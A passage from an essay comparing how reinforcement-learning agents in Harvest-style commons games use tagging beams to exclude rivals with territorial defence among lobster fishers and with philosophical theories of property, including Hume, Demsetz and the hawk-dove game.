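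| HarvestPatch, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* | Out of play for 50 steps, then returns at a random place | 4-step wait between shots |
| Allelopathic Harvest, *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* | Out of play for 200 steps | 200-step wait between shots |
| Allelopathic Harvest, Melting Pot version | Frozen for 25 steps; a second hit within 50 steps removes it for 25 and costs it 10 points | 4-step wait between shots |
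| Harvest, *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* | Moves to a random starting point | None stated |
| Commons Harvest, *SocialJax* | Respawns (reappears on the map) | None stated |
| OpenHarvest, Guo and colleagues | Returns to a starting point, frozen for 12 steps | No points |

### What each kind of hit should produce

Removing agents with the beam reduces the pressure on the apples even if no agent learns from it, because an agent that is out of play can't eat. How much each hit reduces the pressure depends on the length of the time-out. To halve the average number of agents in play over 1,000 steps, a group of twelve needs 500 hits with a 12-step time-out, 240 with a 25-step one and 120 with a 50-step one.

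A long wait between shots limits how many rivals an agent can keep out. In the 2020 version of Allelopathic Harvest, a removed agent stays out for 200 steps, and the shooter must wait 200 steps before firing again. Assuming one target per shot, each agent in play can therefore keep at most one other out, so on average no more than half of the 24 players can be out at once. The 2017 paper mentions no wait, so a single agent in that game could in principle keep all eleven rivals out by landing a hit about every two steps.

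If the beam moves a rival elsewhere, the number of agents in play stays the same. This can still protect a patch, because the rival has to walk back, but it reduces overall apple harvesting only during that walk.

A fine protects the stock only if the target learns to behave differently, because the target stays where it was, with the same apples in reach. A fine of fifty points should be enough to teach it something, since the fines outweigh the apples if eating a certain kind of apple brings a fine more than one time in fifty. But the agent has to connect the fines to eating those apples. If it is fined whether it strips a patch or spares it, the fines give it a reason to avoid the shooter but not to harvest more slowly.

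A time-out also punishes its target, but much less than the fine does. An agent that usually collects an apple every ten steps misses 2.5 apples during a 25-step time-out, a loss one-twentieth the size of the fine.

The two kinds of beam also give a selfish agent different reasons to fire. A time-out lets the shooter eat apples that its rival would have taken. After a fine, the rival is still there and the shooter has lost a point. The shooter then gains only if the rival eats less in future, and it shares that gain with all the other agents.

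Altmann and colleagues measured how much an agent can gain by disabling a rival. In a two-player version of their Harvest game, where a hit stuns its target and agents lose 0.01 points per step, they compared agents that waited for regrowth with agents that stunned their rival and harvested freely.

| How the two agents play | Average reward per step | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait for regrowth and never stun | 0.3 each | 0.6 |
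| Both stun and strip the apples | 0.06 each | 0.12 |
| One stuns and harvests, the other doesn't | 0.9 and −0.01 | 0.89 |

The pair collects the most when one agent keeps the other stunned, although the stunned agent ends with a negative total. These payoffs come from fixed strategies, so they show how much exclusion is worth under this rule but not whether agents would learn it. If the beam imposed a fine instead of a stun, the rival would keep eating and the shooter would lose most of its advantage.

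### Are time-outs more realistic than fines?

One referee questioned whether time-outs are more realistic than fines, and thought this was probably the least clear part of Perolat and colleagues' paper. The referee wanted to see how learning would change if an explicit penalty replaced the lost harvesting time.

The same referee also suggested a better defence, that explicit penalties would directly affect this kind of learning algorithm. If the researchers had wanted to avoid that, according to the referee, they should have said so. The published paper kept the claim about realism and didn't add the comparison.

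The researchers justified the time-out by saying that it acts within the game and not just on the scores. This is true, but it also limits how far their result applies. In a real commons where offenders pay a fine and go straight back to harvesting, punishment doesn't reduce the number of harvesters, so it can't save the stock that way. Whether a time-out is more realistic therefore depends on the commons, and the paper gives no example of one where punishment works by temporary removal.

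### What happened when agents could only fine each other

Hughes and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the referee's comparison, although that comparison wasn't their aim. Five agents played Harvest for 1,000 steps per episode. Each learned separately with A3C, an algorithm that adjusts the agent's policy directly and uses an estimate of future reward as a baseline. An apple regrew in an empty spot with probability 0.005 per step if one apple was nearby, 0.02 if there were two, and 0.05 if there were three or more.

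The selfish agents could fine each other throughout but failed to reach a good outcome for the group. This fits the incentives, since firing lost them a point and brought no immediate benefit.

The researchers then gave some agents an aversion to unequal rewards, using a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt. With $r_i$ for agent $i$'s own reward and $e_i$ for a running sum of its recent rewards in which older ones gradually fade, the agent learns from

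$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\,0)$$

The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for being behind others, and the $\beta$ term penalises it for being ahead. The researchers compare these to envy and guilt, respectively. Every agent could see the others' running sums. The strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

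With five agents and $\alpha = 5$, each point of a rival's lead reduces an envious agent's reward by 5/4 = 1.25 points per step until the lead fades. The envious agent therefore loses more from a rival's apple than it gains from one of its own. A fine takes 50 points off the rival's running sum and eliminates the lead at once, so the envious agent has an immediate reason to fire, as a selfish agent does when the beam imposes a time-out.

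When all five agents had the guilt term, they did slightly better than selfish agents in total reward, apples eaten and sustainability. Envy led to a much larger improvement, even when only one of the five agents had it. The other four were still selfish, so the fines must have changed how they harvested.

The timing of the fines mattered. An agent that eats quickly gets ahead, which triggers envy in other agents, and they fine it while it is still overharvesting. When the researchers delayed the envy signal, effective policing didn't develop. This supports the idea that fines work by teaching the target which behaviour to avoid.

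Each policing hit also takes a total of 51 points from the group, which cancels out the reward from 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues describe the outcome as grossly inefficient because fines used up so much of what the group had gained by harvesting more carefully.

This experiment shows that agents with a beam can save the apples without removing any agent from play. However, it isn't a controlled comparison with the 2017 study, which used twelve agents, a different algorithm and different regrowth rates. It also doesn't show whether the policing agent held a territory, because the published measures don't include where agents went. The other agents may have learned to stay away from it, which would have left it with an area of its own. Hughes and colleagues raise the related possibility that behavior that helps an agent avoid the policing agent may also happen to preserve the apples.

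### Other rules that help a defender

The beam's reach matters most to an agent defending open ground. A beam 5 squares wide and 20 long covers 100 squares, nearly a quarter of the 420 that an agent in the commons game can see. The beam in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* covers nine squares at most and stops at the first player or wall. Guo and colleagues' beam covers four squares.

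An intruder walking straight towards a defender is in range for about 20 steps with the longest of these beams, but only three with the nine-square beam. A defender with a short beam also has to walk up to each intruder, which leaves the other side of its patch unguarded. A shorter beam should therefore weaken territorial defence more than it weakens population reduction, which doesn't depend on where agents are hit.

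It also helps a defender that shots are free apart from the time they take. Suppose every agent collects an apple each ten steps, so that a 25-step time-out leaves 2.5 apples for others. On open ground, eleven agents share them and the shooter gets about 0.23 on average. A fee of 1 point per hit would make that shot a loss. An agent with a patch to itself would get nearly all 2.5 apples and should keep firing. (Agents fighting over the last few apples nearby would gain more than the average, so some tagging on open ground might survive the fee.)

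Walls can protect apples even when no agent guards the apples. *SocialJax* tested mixtures of cooperative agents, trained on a shared reward, and defectors, trained only on their individual rewards. A single defector severely reduced the others' returns on the open map, but it took more than one to do so on the closed map, because a defector that has stripped one room still has to find the entrance to the other.

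Walls also raised the mean return, from 70 on the open map to 191 on the closed one, when another agent's apple was worth a quarter as much to an agent as its own. The researchers attribute this to how the walls divide up the apples. A healthy stock behind walls is therefore weak evidence of exclusion unless we also know that an agent kept others out.

*SocialJax* doesn't change the walls during play. *Should I tear down this wall?* (2020) added or removed walls 30 steps into an episode, but its beam imposed a 30-point penalty. Those experiments therefore can't show how walls help an agent that defends with time-outs.

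The regrowth rule also contributes to the result. In the commons game, apples never regrow in a spot with no others nearby. If they regrew there as fast as in a spot with one apple nearby, an agent could take the last apple without losing any future harvest, and it would have no reason to guard a patch to protect that apple. In HarvestPatch, every apple helps all the others in its patch to regrow and none outside it, so a stripped patch stays empty however many apples remain elsewhere. Sole access is very valuable because an intruder can do permanent damage in one visit.

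*Should I tear down this wall?* weakened this rule because standard algorithms couldn't find a sustainable policy in Harvest. An attempt to collect an apple fails with probability $2^{-k}$ when $k$, the number of apples within 2 squares of it, is less than three. If $k$ leaves out the apple itself, no agent can ever eat the last one, so the restraint that the 2017 agents had to learn is built into the rules.

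### What the 2017 record leaves unclear

Perolat and colleagues give the beam's length as 10 squares for the main group experiment and 20 in general, but they don't specify which length applied on the walled maps or when only one agent was armed. The armed agent that held a corner of the open map could therefore have covered either 50 or 100 squares with each shot.

The paper also doesn't say where a tagged agent reappears. If it reappears where the beam hit it, it is back at the patch after 25 steps. If it reappears at a distant starting point, it also has to walk back, which gives the defender more time.

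The rules give the episode length as 1,000 steps, while the description of a video gives 1,100. This discrepancy matters much less, because it only changes the share of an episode that a tagged agent loses from 2.5% to 2.3%. Two of the three referees asked for the code, which would have settled all these points.

### Has anyone tested the beam itself?

A time-out beam isn't enough by itself to produce a recovery. Caftory and colleagues saw a recovery with deep Q-networks, in the single run they report, but not with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) under any of the settings they tried, even after long training. They suspect that PPO gets stuck because it learns only from recent play, which is all greedy once the collapse has begun.

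This makes the results from *SocialJax* harder to interpret. In its games, a beam hit only makes the target respawn, and selfish agents trained with PPO depleted the resources on every map.

| Map | Mean return, selfish | Mean return, shared reward | Apples left, selfish | Apples left, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| Closed | 71 | 338 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Partnership | 69 | 342 | 1.4 | 17.8 |

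The selfish agents gained almost nothing from the rooms, whereas selfish agents in the 2021 Melting Pot experiments collected several times as much in closed rooms as on open ground. The weaker beam may explain the difference, but so may the algorithm, since PPO agents also failed in Caftory and colleagues' study, which used a full time-out. *SocialJax* got nearly the same results when it trained agents with separate networks, so the failure probably wasn't due to a shared network preventing agents from specialising as defenders.

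In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, the apples did recover and tagging fell towards zero under most of the algorithms, so those agents were mostly not relying on the beam.

None of these studies changed only the beam. The table lists four changes to the 2017 game that would help separate the effect of reducing the population from the effect of defending a patch, along with the closest published run to each. The predictions follow from the reasoning above and could be wrong.

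| Change to the 2017 game | If population reduction explains the recovery | If defence explains the healthy patch | Closest published run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No beam, but random time-outs at the same rate | The stock still recovers | No patch stays healthier than the rest | None found |
| Time-outs of 12 steps | Recovery takes about twice as many hits | The defender has to repel each rival more often | Guo and colleagues, with language models |
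| Hits move the target but don't remove it | The stock doesn't recover | The patch stays healthy if rivals land far away | *SocialJax*, with PPO |
| Each hit costs the shooter 1 point | Tagging on open ground fades and the stock collapses | The defender keeps firing | Hughes and colleagues, with fines and no time-outs |

To set the random time-outs, researchers could record when each agent in a mature group was out of play, then train a new group without beams and remove its agents at the same moments. The new group would have the same number of harvesters at each step as the mature group, but no agent could choose whom to remove or where.

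The 2017 Gathering experiments varied the length of the time-out, but they couldn't show how shorter time-outs would affect the stock of apples, because apples in that game always grow back.

Computing time is much less of an obstacle than it was. *SocialJax* can run a billion steps of a simple two-player game in under three hours, while Melting Pot would take an estimated 150 to 1,300 hours with two standard training libraries. SocialJax's harvest games are slower, and someone would have to add a time-out and a learner like the one from 2017. The four tests could then run on the same map, with only the beam or the time-out rule changed.

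## Do people and animals divide up a depleting resource in the same way?

The missing runs with a changed beam would show how far the agents' behaviour depends on the designers' rules. Comparing the agents with people and animals is another check, because people and animals have to defend resources with whatever means they have. Perolat and colleagues cite laboratory experiments and lobster fisheries as human parallels to what their agents learned. In several of these cases people divided up a resource they could have exhausted, though mostly in groups and often by talking.

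### When is a territory worth defending?

The biologist Jerram Brown (1964) argued in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* that an animal should defend an area only if it gains more from exclusive use than it loses by defending the area. This condition is called economic defendability. In *Human Territoriality*, Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith (1978) applied it to people. They counted an area as a territory if a person or group keeps it more or less to itself, whether by force or by signals.

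Defending a territory gives the holder more food and a better idea of how much is left, since nobody else is harvesting it. It also takes time and energy and risks injury or loss. According to Turner (2010), in *Social and environmental drivers of fishers’ spatial behaviour*, the theory predicts territories where a resource is abundant and predictable. If the resource is scarce or unpredictable, moving around may work better than guarding one place. If there is so much that nobody runs short, guarding it is pointless.

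An example with invented numbers shows why defence is worthwhile only in the middle range. Suppose four agents share a patch equally, and each can pick at most 50 apples in a given period. Keeping the other three out takes an agent time it could have used to pick 5 apples elsewhere.

| Apples the patch supplies | Agent's share without defence | Agent's harvest with defence, minus the cost | Gain from defending |
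|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 100 | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| 200 | 50 | 45 | −5 |

Here defence is worthwhile if the patch supplies between about 7 and 180 apples. A wall that reduced the apples lost to defence from 5 to 1 would make even the poorest patch worth defending. Depletion also favours defence. In the table, sharing is assumed to leave the supply unchanged, but in the commons game four agents might strip the patch, and each would then get less than a quarter of what a careful owner could harvest.

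The 2017 results mostly fit this theory. On the four maps, outcomes were less equal where each region had a single entrance, and the early leader's advantage persisted where one of those regions was also richer. We would expect both if agents defend ground that is easy to guard or especially productive. But the researchers measured equality and earnings, not how much of a region each agent kept to itself.

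Gathering, the earlier two-player game, fits the upper limit, because agents didn't learn to attack when apples returned faster than one agent could eat them. There was no sign of a lower limit, since agents fired more as apples became scarcer. However, the apples always came back in the same small area after a fixed delay, so they were scarce but predictable.

Nobody seems to have tested how much predictable apple locations matter to the agents. In the commons game, apples grow in the same places throughout training, so an agent that learns to hold a good corner can use that knowledge in every episode. Researchers could test this by moving the dense clusters at random during an episode. If economic defendability explains the territories, agents should then hold ground less often, even with the same total number of apples.

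### Dividing a screen by agreement

In *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) studied people harvesting a renewable resource on a computer screen in real time. (TURFs are territorial use rights in fisheries, which reserve an area for particular fishers.) Anyone could harvest anywhere in all three rounds of the experiment. Participants who couldn't communicate used up the resource quickly every time. When they could talk face to face, they informally agreed to divide up the space and harvest more slowly.

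The Computational Model Library's *Token Foraging in a Commons Dilemma* simulates experiments of this kind. Four players share a grid of 28 by 28 cells for four minutes, so an equal division would give each player a 14 by 14 block. People can agree on this division in one sentence. The software doesn't have to enforce the boundaries, but each player has to trust the others to stay in their own blocks.

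In Janssen and Ostrom's experiment, territories therefore came from agreement, whereas the armed agent of 2017 used force. The participants also knew about property before they arrived, and some had taken part in an earlier experiment that used private property to control harvesting. These veterans made more effective rules than newcomers, but their rules imitated the earlier private property. The newcomers needed an extra round to manage the resource equally well, and came up with a wider variety of rules.

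*Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008) describes a related experiment in which participants could invest in replacing open access with private property, and half of them did. Groups that had private property in the second round made different decisions when open access returned in the third. The 2017 agents started without any concept of property, so they provide better evidence that trial and error alone can lead to exclusion.

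People did much worse when they could punish each other but not talk. In the 2010 experiment that the commons game adapts, Janssen and colleagues put five people on a shared grid and, in some rounds, let each person pay one token to fine another person two. Groups that could neither talk nor punish used up the tokens within about the first 90 seconds of a four-minute round. Fines alone didn't help, and people who had been fined behaved no differently from the rest.

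The researchers suggest that people found a fine with no explanation hard to understand, because it could mean that they had taken too much, moved too fast or harvested in the wrong place. When people could talk, those who were fined did slow down. A fine can therefore protect a boundary only if the person fined knows where the boundary is.

A time-out, by contrast, works even if its target learns nothing. The comparison between people and agents is therefore also a comparison between two kinds of punishment, and the fine was small. Researchers could separate the effect of the punishment from the difference between people and agents by having people play the commons game itself, with time-outs and no chance to talk.

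Even when they could communicate, people did not always divide up the space. The groups in the 2010 experiment discussed both where and when to harvest, and a common plan was for everyone to wait for a set time while the tokens grew back. Waiting can save the resource without territories, but everyone has to start and stop together, which the 2017 agents had no way to arrange.

An agreement about space also depends on people being able to see whether others keep to it. In *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, Janssen (2013) found that when participants could talk, limiting what they knew about each other's actions made it harder to set up effective arrangements. But in the first round, groups with more of this information depleted the resource faster. Another experiment by Janssen and others found that restricting communication affected groups more than limiting information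 did.

### Who wins a contested patch?

In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) had ten participants control characters in a virtual world, where they foraged for food worth real money and could fight each other for it. In one version the food was spread evenly, and in the other it grew in patches.

When food was in patches, whoever arrived first was more likely to win. When food was spread evenly, damaging fights were rare and arriving first gave no advantage. This fits economic defendability, since a rich patch is worth fighting over but a single item usually isn't. DeScioli and Wilson concluded that people follow a convention of ownership to avoid damaging fights, as many animals do.

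However, the first to arrive may also have had practical advantages, such as more time to eat before the fight. Their wins alone don't show that latecomers gave way because they accepted the first arrival's claim.

The 2017 agents had no memory, so they couldn't follow a rule about who came first. They could have learned to stay away from any rival standing among apples, which would often protect the first to arrive. But this rule would also protect an intruder that had removed the holder and taken its place.

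### Lobster territories in Maine

Lobster fishers in Maine hold territories in groups. Turner explains that the lobsters' distribution varies with the season and from year to year, so a fisher confined to a small private area would struggle to make a living. Economic defendability would also predict group territories, because a large area gives a more predictable catch than a small one but takes more than one boat to defend.

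*Capturing the Commons*, a study of how these territories have changed, describes how the system works. To catch lobsters, a person needs a state licence and must be accepted by a harbour's fishers, known as a "gang". Members can set traps only in the gang's traditional territory. If outsiders repeatedly cross the boundary, fishers secretly destroy their gear. The state did not recognise the traditional territories, and destroying gear to defend them was illegal.

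Destroying a trap partly resembles both the fining beam and the time-out beam. It costs the owner money, as a fine does, and also leaves them with one trap fewer until they replace it. If enough traps are out of use at once, there is less fishing overall, much as time-outs reduce the number of agents harvesting.

Acheson and Gardner (2005), in *Spatial Strategies and Territoriality in the Maine Lobster Industry*, modelled the decision to invade or defend a territory as a game. They identified three stages in the territorial system over the past century and explained each as a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium shifted as fishers got better technology, travel costs and lobster grounds changed, groups became more or less able to organise, and law enforcement improved. The fishers' decision is much like the one neighbours face in *Territory: Rooms*, where invading is worthwhile only if the chance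 of winning is high enough. But Acheson and Gardner fitted their model to stages that had already happened, which is a weaker test than predicting a new one.

Some boundaries moved without much help from the state. As boats improved, fishers set traps farther offshore, occupied productive spots for long periods and later defended them. Two islands instead asked the state for protection, and it gave Swans Island a special conservation zone in 1984 and Monhegan one in 1995. The islanders accepted stricter fishing rules than those in the rest of the state, and in return wardens kept out fishers from other harbours.

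*Capturing the Commons* concludes that boundaries changed because people were fighting over access to lobsters, and that conservation was a secondary concern. The 2017 agents also tagged each other mainly to compete for access to the resource.

It is less clear how much the territories helped the lobsters. Turner cites work by Acheson that links the territories to more lobsters per trap, more large lobsters and higher profits. But the catch per trap can rise just because fewer traps compete for the same lobsters. The greater number of large lobsters is better evidence of a healthier stock, since it suggests that more lobsters survived long enough to grow.

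Fishers also protected lobsters in ways that didn't involve keeping others out. Since 1917, they have cut a V-shaped notch in the tails of egg-bearing females and thrown them back, so that whoever catches one later knows to release it (New England Public Media, 2018). They also pushed for limits on the size of lobsters they could keep. These measures may explain much of the state's lobster boom. Territories existed long before the boom, so their existence alone can't explain its timing.

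Territories may still have helped indirectly. Turner notes that they made it easier for fishers to agree on voluntary trap limits and closed seasons. If so, exclusion and restraint worked together, and the catch figures can't show how much each contributed.

### A weaker system in Northumberland

Turner studied a similar fishery in north-east England, where territories were less secure. She interviewed 44 fishers in 2009, 94% of those active in the ports she chose. She also used boat sightings from 2004 to 2008 to map the area where 95% of each port's fishing took place, and calculated how much of that area no other port used.

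| Port | Active boats in 2009 | Main fishing area (km²) | Share used by no other port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amble | 17 | 260 | 63% |
| Blyth | 11 | 188 | 47% |
| Boulmer and Craster | 4 | 188 | 19% |
| Holy Island | 6 | 76 | 62% |
| Seahouses | 9 | 257 | 69% |

Thirty of the 44 fishers said that the sea belonged to everybody or nobody, and none claimed exclusive use of any ground. But they often called other ports' grounds "theirs", and some remembered boundaries that nobody would have crossed in the past.

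The worst conflict was around Boulmer and Craster, two villages whose fishing area had the least exclusive use of all. Boats from Amble had moved north into it, and local fishers tried to hold their ground. Seahouses had far more water to itself and only a little conflict with Holy Island, its neighbour. So frequent fighting can mean that a territory is failing, while a secure one needs little defence. This is a reason not to measure territories in the commons game by counting tags. (Little overlap isn't proof of a territory either, since boats may avoid distant grounds just to save fuel.)

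Fishers defended their grounds by laying pots where they would block newcomers, shunning outsiders, and sometimes damaging gear. One fisher described cutting an Amble boat's rope and tying it back together with a big knot, so that the owner would know he had laid his gear over someone else's. Others found their marker buoys cut off and their pots piled in a heap. One Amble fisher stopped going north because the longer journey and the time lost clearing up made the trip no longer worthwhile.

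Much of this fits economic defendability. Boulmer and Craster had good ground nearby, which was worth defending and invading. Amble had poor ground on either side, so few outsiders came. Faster boats and satellite navigation made distant grounds easier to reach and reduced the advantage of local knowledge. Boulmer had also lost about two thirds of its boats within the fishers' lifetimes. One skipper remembered large, organised attacks on intruders' gear but thought too few boats remained to risk retaliation.

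Economic defendability may not be the whole explanation. Turner, Gray and colleagues (2013), in *Territoriality as a Driver of Fishers' Spatial Behavior*, concluded that group territories in this fishery depended more on social norms than on economic calculation. They also found that these norms were giving way to a rule of "first come first served". Some fishers said they stayed off a neighbour's ground because they were brought up that way. But a norm can also last because people lose little by following it, and it is hard to learn from interviews whether they would still follow it if breaking it were very profitable.

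Boulmer and Craster also show that fishers can stop holding back when they lose control of a territory. One fisher remembered a year when local fishers agreed to leave the lobsters, which were in poor condition, until mid-September, and asked neighbouring ports to do the same. Now anyone who waited would find that "within a fortnight there's nothing left". An agent in the commons game faces the same problem when it spares the last apple in a patch and a rival eats it.

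### What people can do that the agents can't

Fishers recognise boats from Amble, remember old disputes and can accept a local boat while driving off a stranger. The 2017 agents couldn't tell their rivals apart, so they could learn that a place was dangerous but not that a particular neighbour was trustworthy.

People can also start with a mild sanction and save harsher ones for those who come back. The knot in the rope was a warning, and in Maine repeated trespass led fishers to destroy gear. The 2017 beam had only one strength, and even with a weaker second beam, the agents couldn't have reserved the stronger one for repeat offenders.

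Memory also makes force riskier. In Northumberland, fishers avoided cutting each other's gear because the owner might retaliate, perhaps against the wrong person, and the dispute could spread. Participants in Janssen and colleagues' 2010 experiment said that when they couldn't talk to each other, fear of retaliation was an important reason for not fining others. Giving the agents memory and distinct colours could therefore lead to more respect for boundaries, or to longer feuds.

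Group defence also changes the incentives inside a territory. The armed agent that held a corner of the map could expect to get most of the apples it spared. In a lobster fishery, the boats from one harbour still compete with each other after keeping outsiders away, and Turner's fishers described a scramble for the best spots within each port. Their territory is a smaller commons, which can be enough to prevent depletion if few harvesters share it, as it was for the groups of up to four agents in Commons Harvest. Otherwise the members also have to limit their own fishing. A Maine law passed in 1995 lets licence holders in each zone of the coast do this by a two-thirds vote on how many traps each person may use.

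## Is a defended patch property?

The fishers of Northumberland said that nobody owned the sea, yet they called other ports' grounds "theirs". It is similarly unclear whether an agent in the 2017 commons game owns the patch it holds, because ownership usually means more than control. Perolat and colleagues call anyone with sole access to a resource its owner, and they describe the corner of the map that the armed agent controlled as "privatized", in quotation marks.

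In *Of the rules, which determine property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume wrote that we possess a thing when we have the power to use, move, alter or destroy it as we please. This power is more or less certain depending on how likely someone is to interrupt us, so he thought it was often impossible to tell exactly when possession begins or ends. In these terms, the armed agent possesses its corner, and an agent guarding a single corridor possesses its room more securely.

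Property also depends on how other people behave. Hume described property as possession that a society's rules have made stable. In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), Demsetz writes that an owner has other people's consent to act in certain ways and expects the community to stop anyone who interferes. Eswaran and Neary quote the legal scholar Epstein, who called the essence of property "a claim to bind the rest of the world" and argued that nobody can create such a claim by acting alone.

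### Which rights do the agents have?

Ownership combines several rights, and people often hold some without the others. *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) lists five that matter for a shared resource such as a fishery. The table gives the paper's definition of each right and the closest equivalent an agent has in the commons game, Melting Pot's closed rooms and the Territory games, where agents claim walls by painting them.

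| Right | What it allows | Armed agent | Room holder | Territory claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Entering the resource | Can enter | Can enter | Doesn't need to be there |
| Withdrawal | Taking what it produces | Can harvest | Can harvest | Receives the reward automatically |
| Management | Regulating how others use it, and improving it | Controls only its own harvest | Controls only its own harvest | Has almost nothing to manage |
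| Exclusion | Deciding who may enter | Can remove rivals | Can remove rivals | Game denies others the reward, but they can repaint the wall |
| Alienation | Selling or leasing the rights to manage or exclude | No | No | No |

Schlager and Ostrom call someone with all five rights an owner. A proprietor has all of them except alienation, a claimant also lacks exclusion, and an authorised user has only access and withdrawal. Judged by what it can do, the armed agent is close to a proprietor, like the Maine lobster gangs.

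But most of the entries in the table are abilities, not rights. In Schlager and Ostrom's account, a right gives somebody else a duty to observe it, and it comes from a rule, which is a shared understanding that applies to more than one person. They call a plan that someone adopts only for their own conduct a strategy. Tagging whoever comes near a cluster of apples is a strategy. They call people who use a resource without any rights squatters. Squatters use it at their own risk and have no authority behind them if someone challenges them. The armed agent is in this position, except that none of its rivals can challenge it.

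Property can exist without a government, so the lack of one isn't what disqualifies a defended patch. Schlager and Ostrom count rights that users define and enforce among themselves as real, though less secure than legal ones. The Maine gangs had such rights because fishers in each harbour agreed on who could enter and how they could fish.

The Territory claimant has the best case for a true right of withdrawal, because the game gives the reward from a wall only to the agent that last painted it. However, a rival can become the new owner just by repainting the wall. Throughout the Territory games, property belongs to whoever currently holds it. Hume thought this rule was a natural way for a new society to start but disastrous to keep, because it would rule out returning stolen goods and would reward every injustice.

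### The case for calling it property

The armed agent's incentives resemble an owner's. Demsetz considered land that everyone in a community may hunt on. People overhunt it, as fishers overfish a shared ground, because most of the later loss falls on others. An owner who can exclude others bears that loss and can expect to benefit from sparing some animals.

Harold Demsetz argued that property rights develop once the benefit of making people bear the costs they impose on others exceeds the expense of negotiating and policing the rights. His main example is the Montagnais, a people living around Quebec. Before the fur trade, they hunted mainly for food, and the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock, whose research he used, found no sign of private hunting land. The trade made furs more valuable and increased hunting, and families then began to divide up the forest. Some families on the Labrador Peninsula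 hunted a different quarter of their territory each year and kept the centre in reserve.

Demsetz's account could fit agents that learn by trial and error, because he didn't claim that people set out to solve the problem of overuse and described the changes in law and custom as partly "hit-and-miss". Exclusion without legal backing may also protect a resource. Schlager and Ostrom report that lobster stocks in Maine were 22% to 50% denser on grounds that fishers defended than on undefended grounds, depending on the season.

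Demsetz's argument covers more than an owner's care for their own stock, but the rest of it doesn't carry over to the game. An owner who can sell or lease land has a reason to consider how much others would pay to use it. The armed agent can't accept payment, so it has no reason to let in another agent that would gain far more from the apples than the armed agent would lose. Private owners can also bargain with a few affected neighbours instead of with everybody, but the agents can't bargain at all.

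The part that does carry over requires only secure control. An agent that can reliably keep rivals out should spare its apples, whether those rivals recognise its claim or would strip the patch at the first opportunity. A healthy patch is therefore evidence of secure possession but little evidence of property.

### The case against

As far as the published results show, other agents stayed out of the corner because the armed agent removed them when they came near. They had no beams, so they couldn't have enforced the armed agent's claim. Even with beams, an agent might tag a rival raiding someone else's patch only if that left more apples for itself.

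The armed agent's control also ends when it leaves. Nothing in the game marks the patch as taken, so the next agent to arrive can eat the apples without risk. Hume used almost the same example. He thought someone about to pluck an apple has no reason to complain if a quicker person takes it first, but a hunter who has run a hare to exhaustion would think it unjust for another to seize it.

Human claims often outlast the holder's presence. Demsetz quotes an account of hunters near Quebec who claimed beaver houses by marking them when they found them. As an exception, a starving person could kill and eat another's beaver but had to leave the fur and the tail. Schlager and Ostrom report that on the island of Jambudwip in the Bay of Bengal, a crew that chooses a fishing spot keeps it for the whole season. Even if the crew moves its net elsewhere, others have to ask before using the empty spot.

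A claimed wall in Territory partly passes this test, because its owner can leave and still receive the reward. But nothing stops a neighbour from claiming the wall while the owner is away.

### Ownership as a convention

The agents' lack of courts and language does not rule out their having property. Hume argued that property began as a convention, which he distinguished from a promise. Each person sees that it is in their interest to leave others' goods alone, provided the others do the same. He compared this to two men rowing a boat, who keep time without having promised anything. The convention grows slowly, as people repeatedly experience the trouble of breaking it.

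Hume's claim is close to a description of independent learners, whose behaviour changes only through experience. Sugden (2005), in *Property*, took up the claim and asked whether self-enforcing rules of property could evolve among purely self-interested people without formal law. Crawford (2022) quotes Sugden's answer about conventions in general, that "a society can be ordered without anyone ordering it".

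Hodgson accepts that this approach explains a good deal about societies where the state is weak or absent, but objects that it underrates what law and the state add. If he is right, a patch held by convention among agents would resemble customary possession more than modern legal property, though it would still be much closer to property than a patch that one agent holds by force.

Hume's convention needs each side to have something the other leaves alone. In the 2017 experiment, the eleven unarmed agents had no patches that the armed agent respected in return, so they gained nothing by respecting its patch. Territory: Rooms comes closer to his example because every agent starts with walls of its own that it could lose.

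### When does it pay to respect an owner?

The hawk–dove game is a simple model from biology of how such a convention could sustain itself. Two animals meet over a prize worth $V$, and each either fights or yields. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets $V$ and the other gets nothing. If both yield, each gets $V/2$ on average. If both fight, each is equally likely to win the prize or suffer an injury that lowers its payoff by $C$, so the average payoff is $(V-C)/2$.

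Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The logic of asymmetric contests*, looked for evolutionarily stable strategies in contests like this. A strategy is stable if, once everyone follows it, no alternative does better. One candidate is the "bourgeois" rule, under which owners fight and intruders yield.

Suppose every animal is the owner in half of its contests. Between two bourgeois animals, the owner always gets the prize without a fight, so each averages

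$$\tfrac12 V + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac{V}{2}.$$

An animal that always fights also wins easily when it is the owner, but as an intruder it meets an owner that fights back. Its average is

$$\tfrac12 V + \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{V-C}{2}.$$

| Strategy against a bourgeois opponent | Prize 2, injury cost 4 | Prize 4, injury cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 1 | 2 |
| Always fight | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Always yield | 0.5 | 1 |

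With a prize of $V = 2$ and an injury cost of $C = 4$, the bourgeois rule is the best response to itself, so it is stable. With $V = 4$ and $C = 2$, an animal that always fights does better against the rule, and animals stop respecting ownership. In general, the rule is stable only if $V$ is less than $C$.

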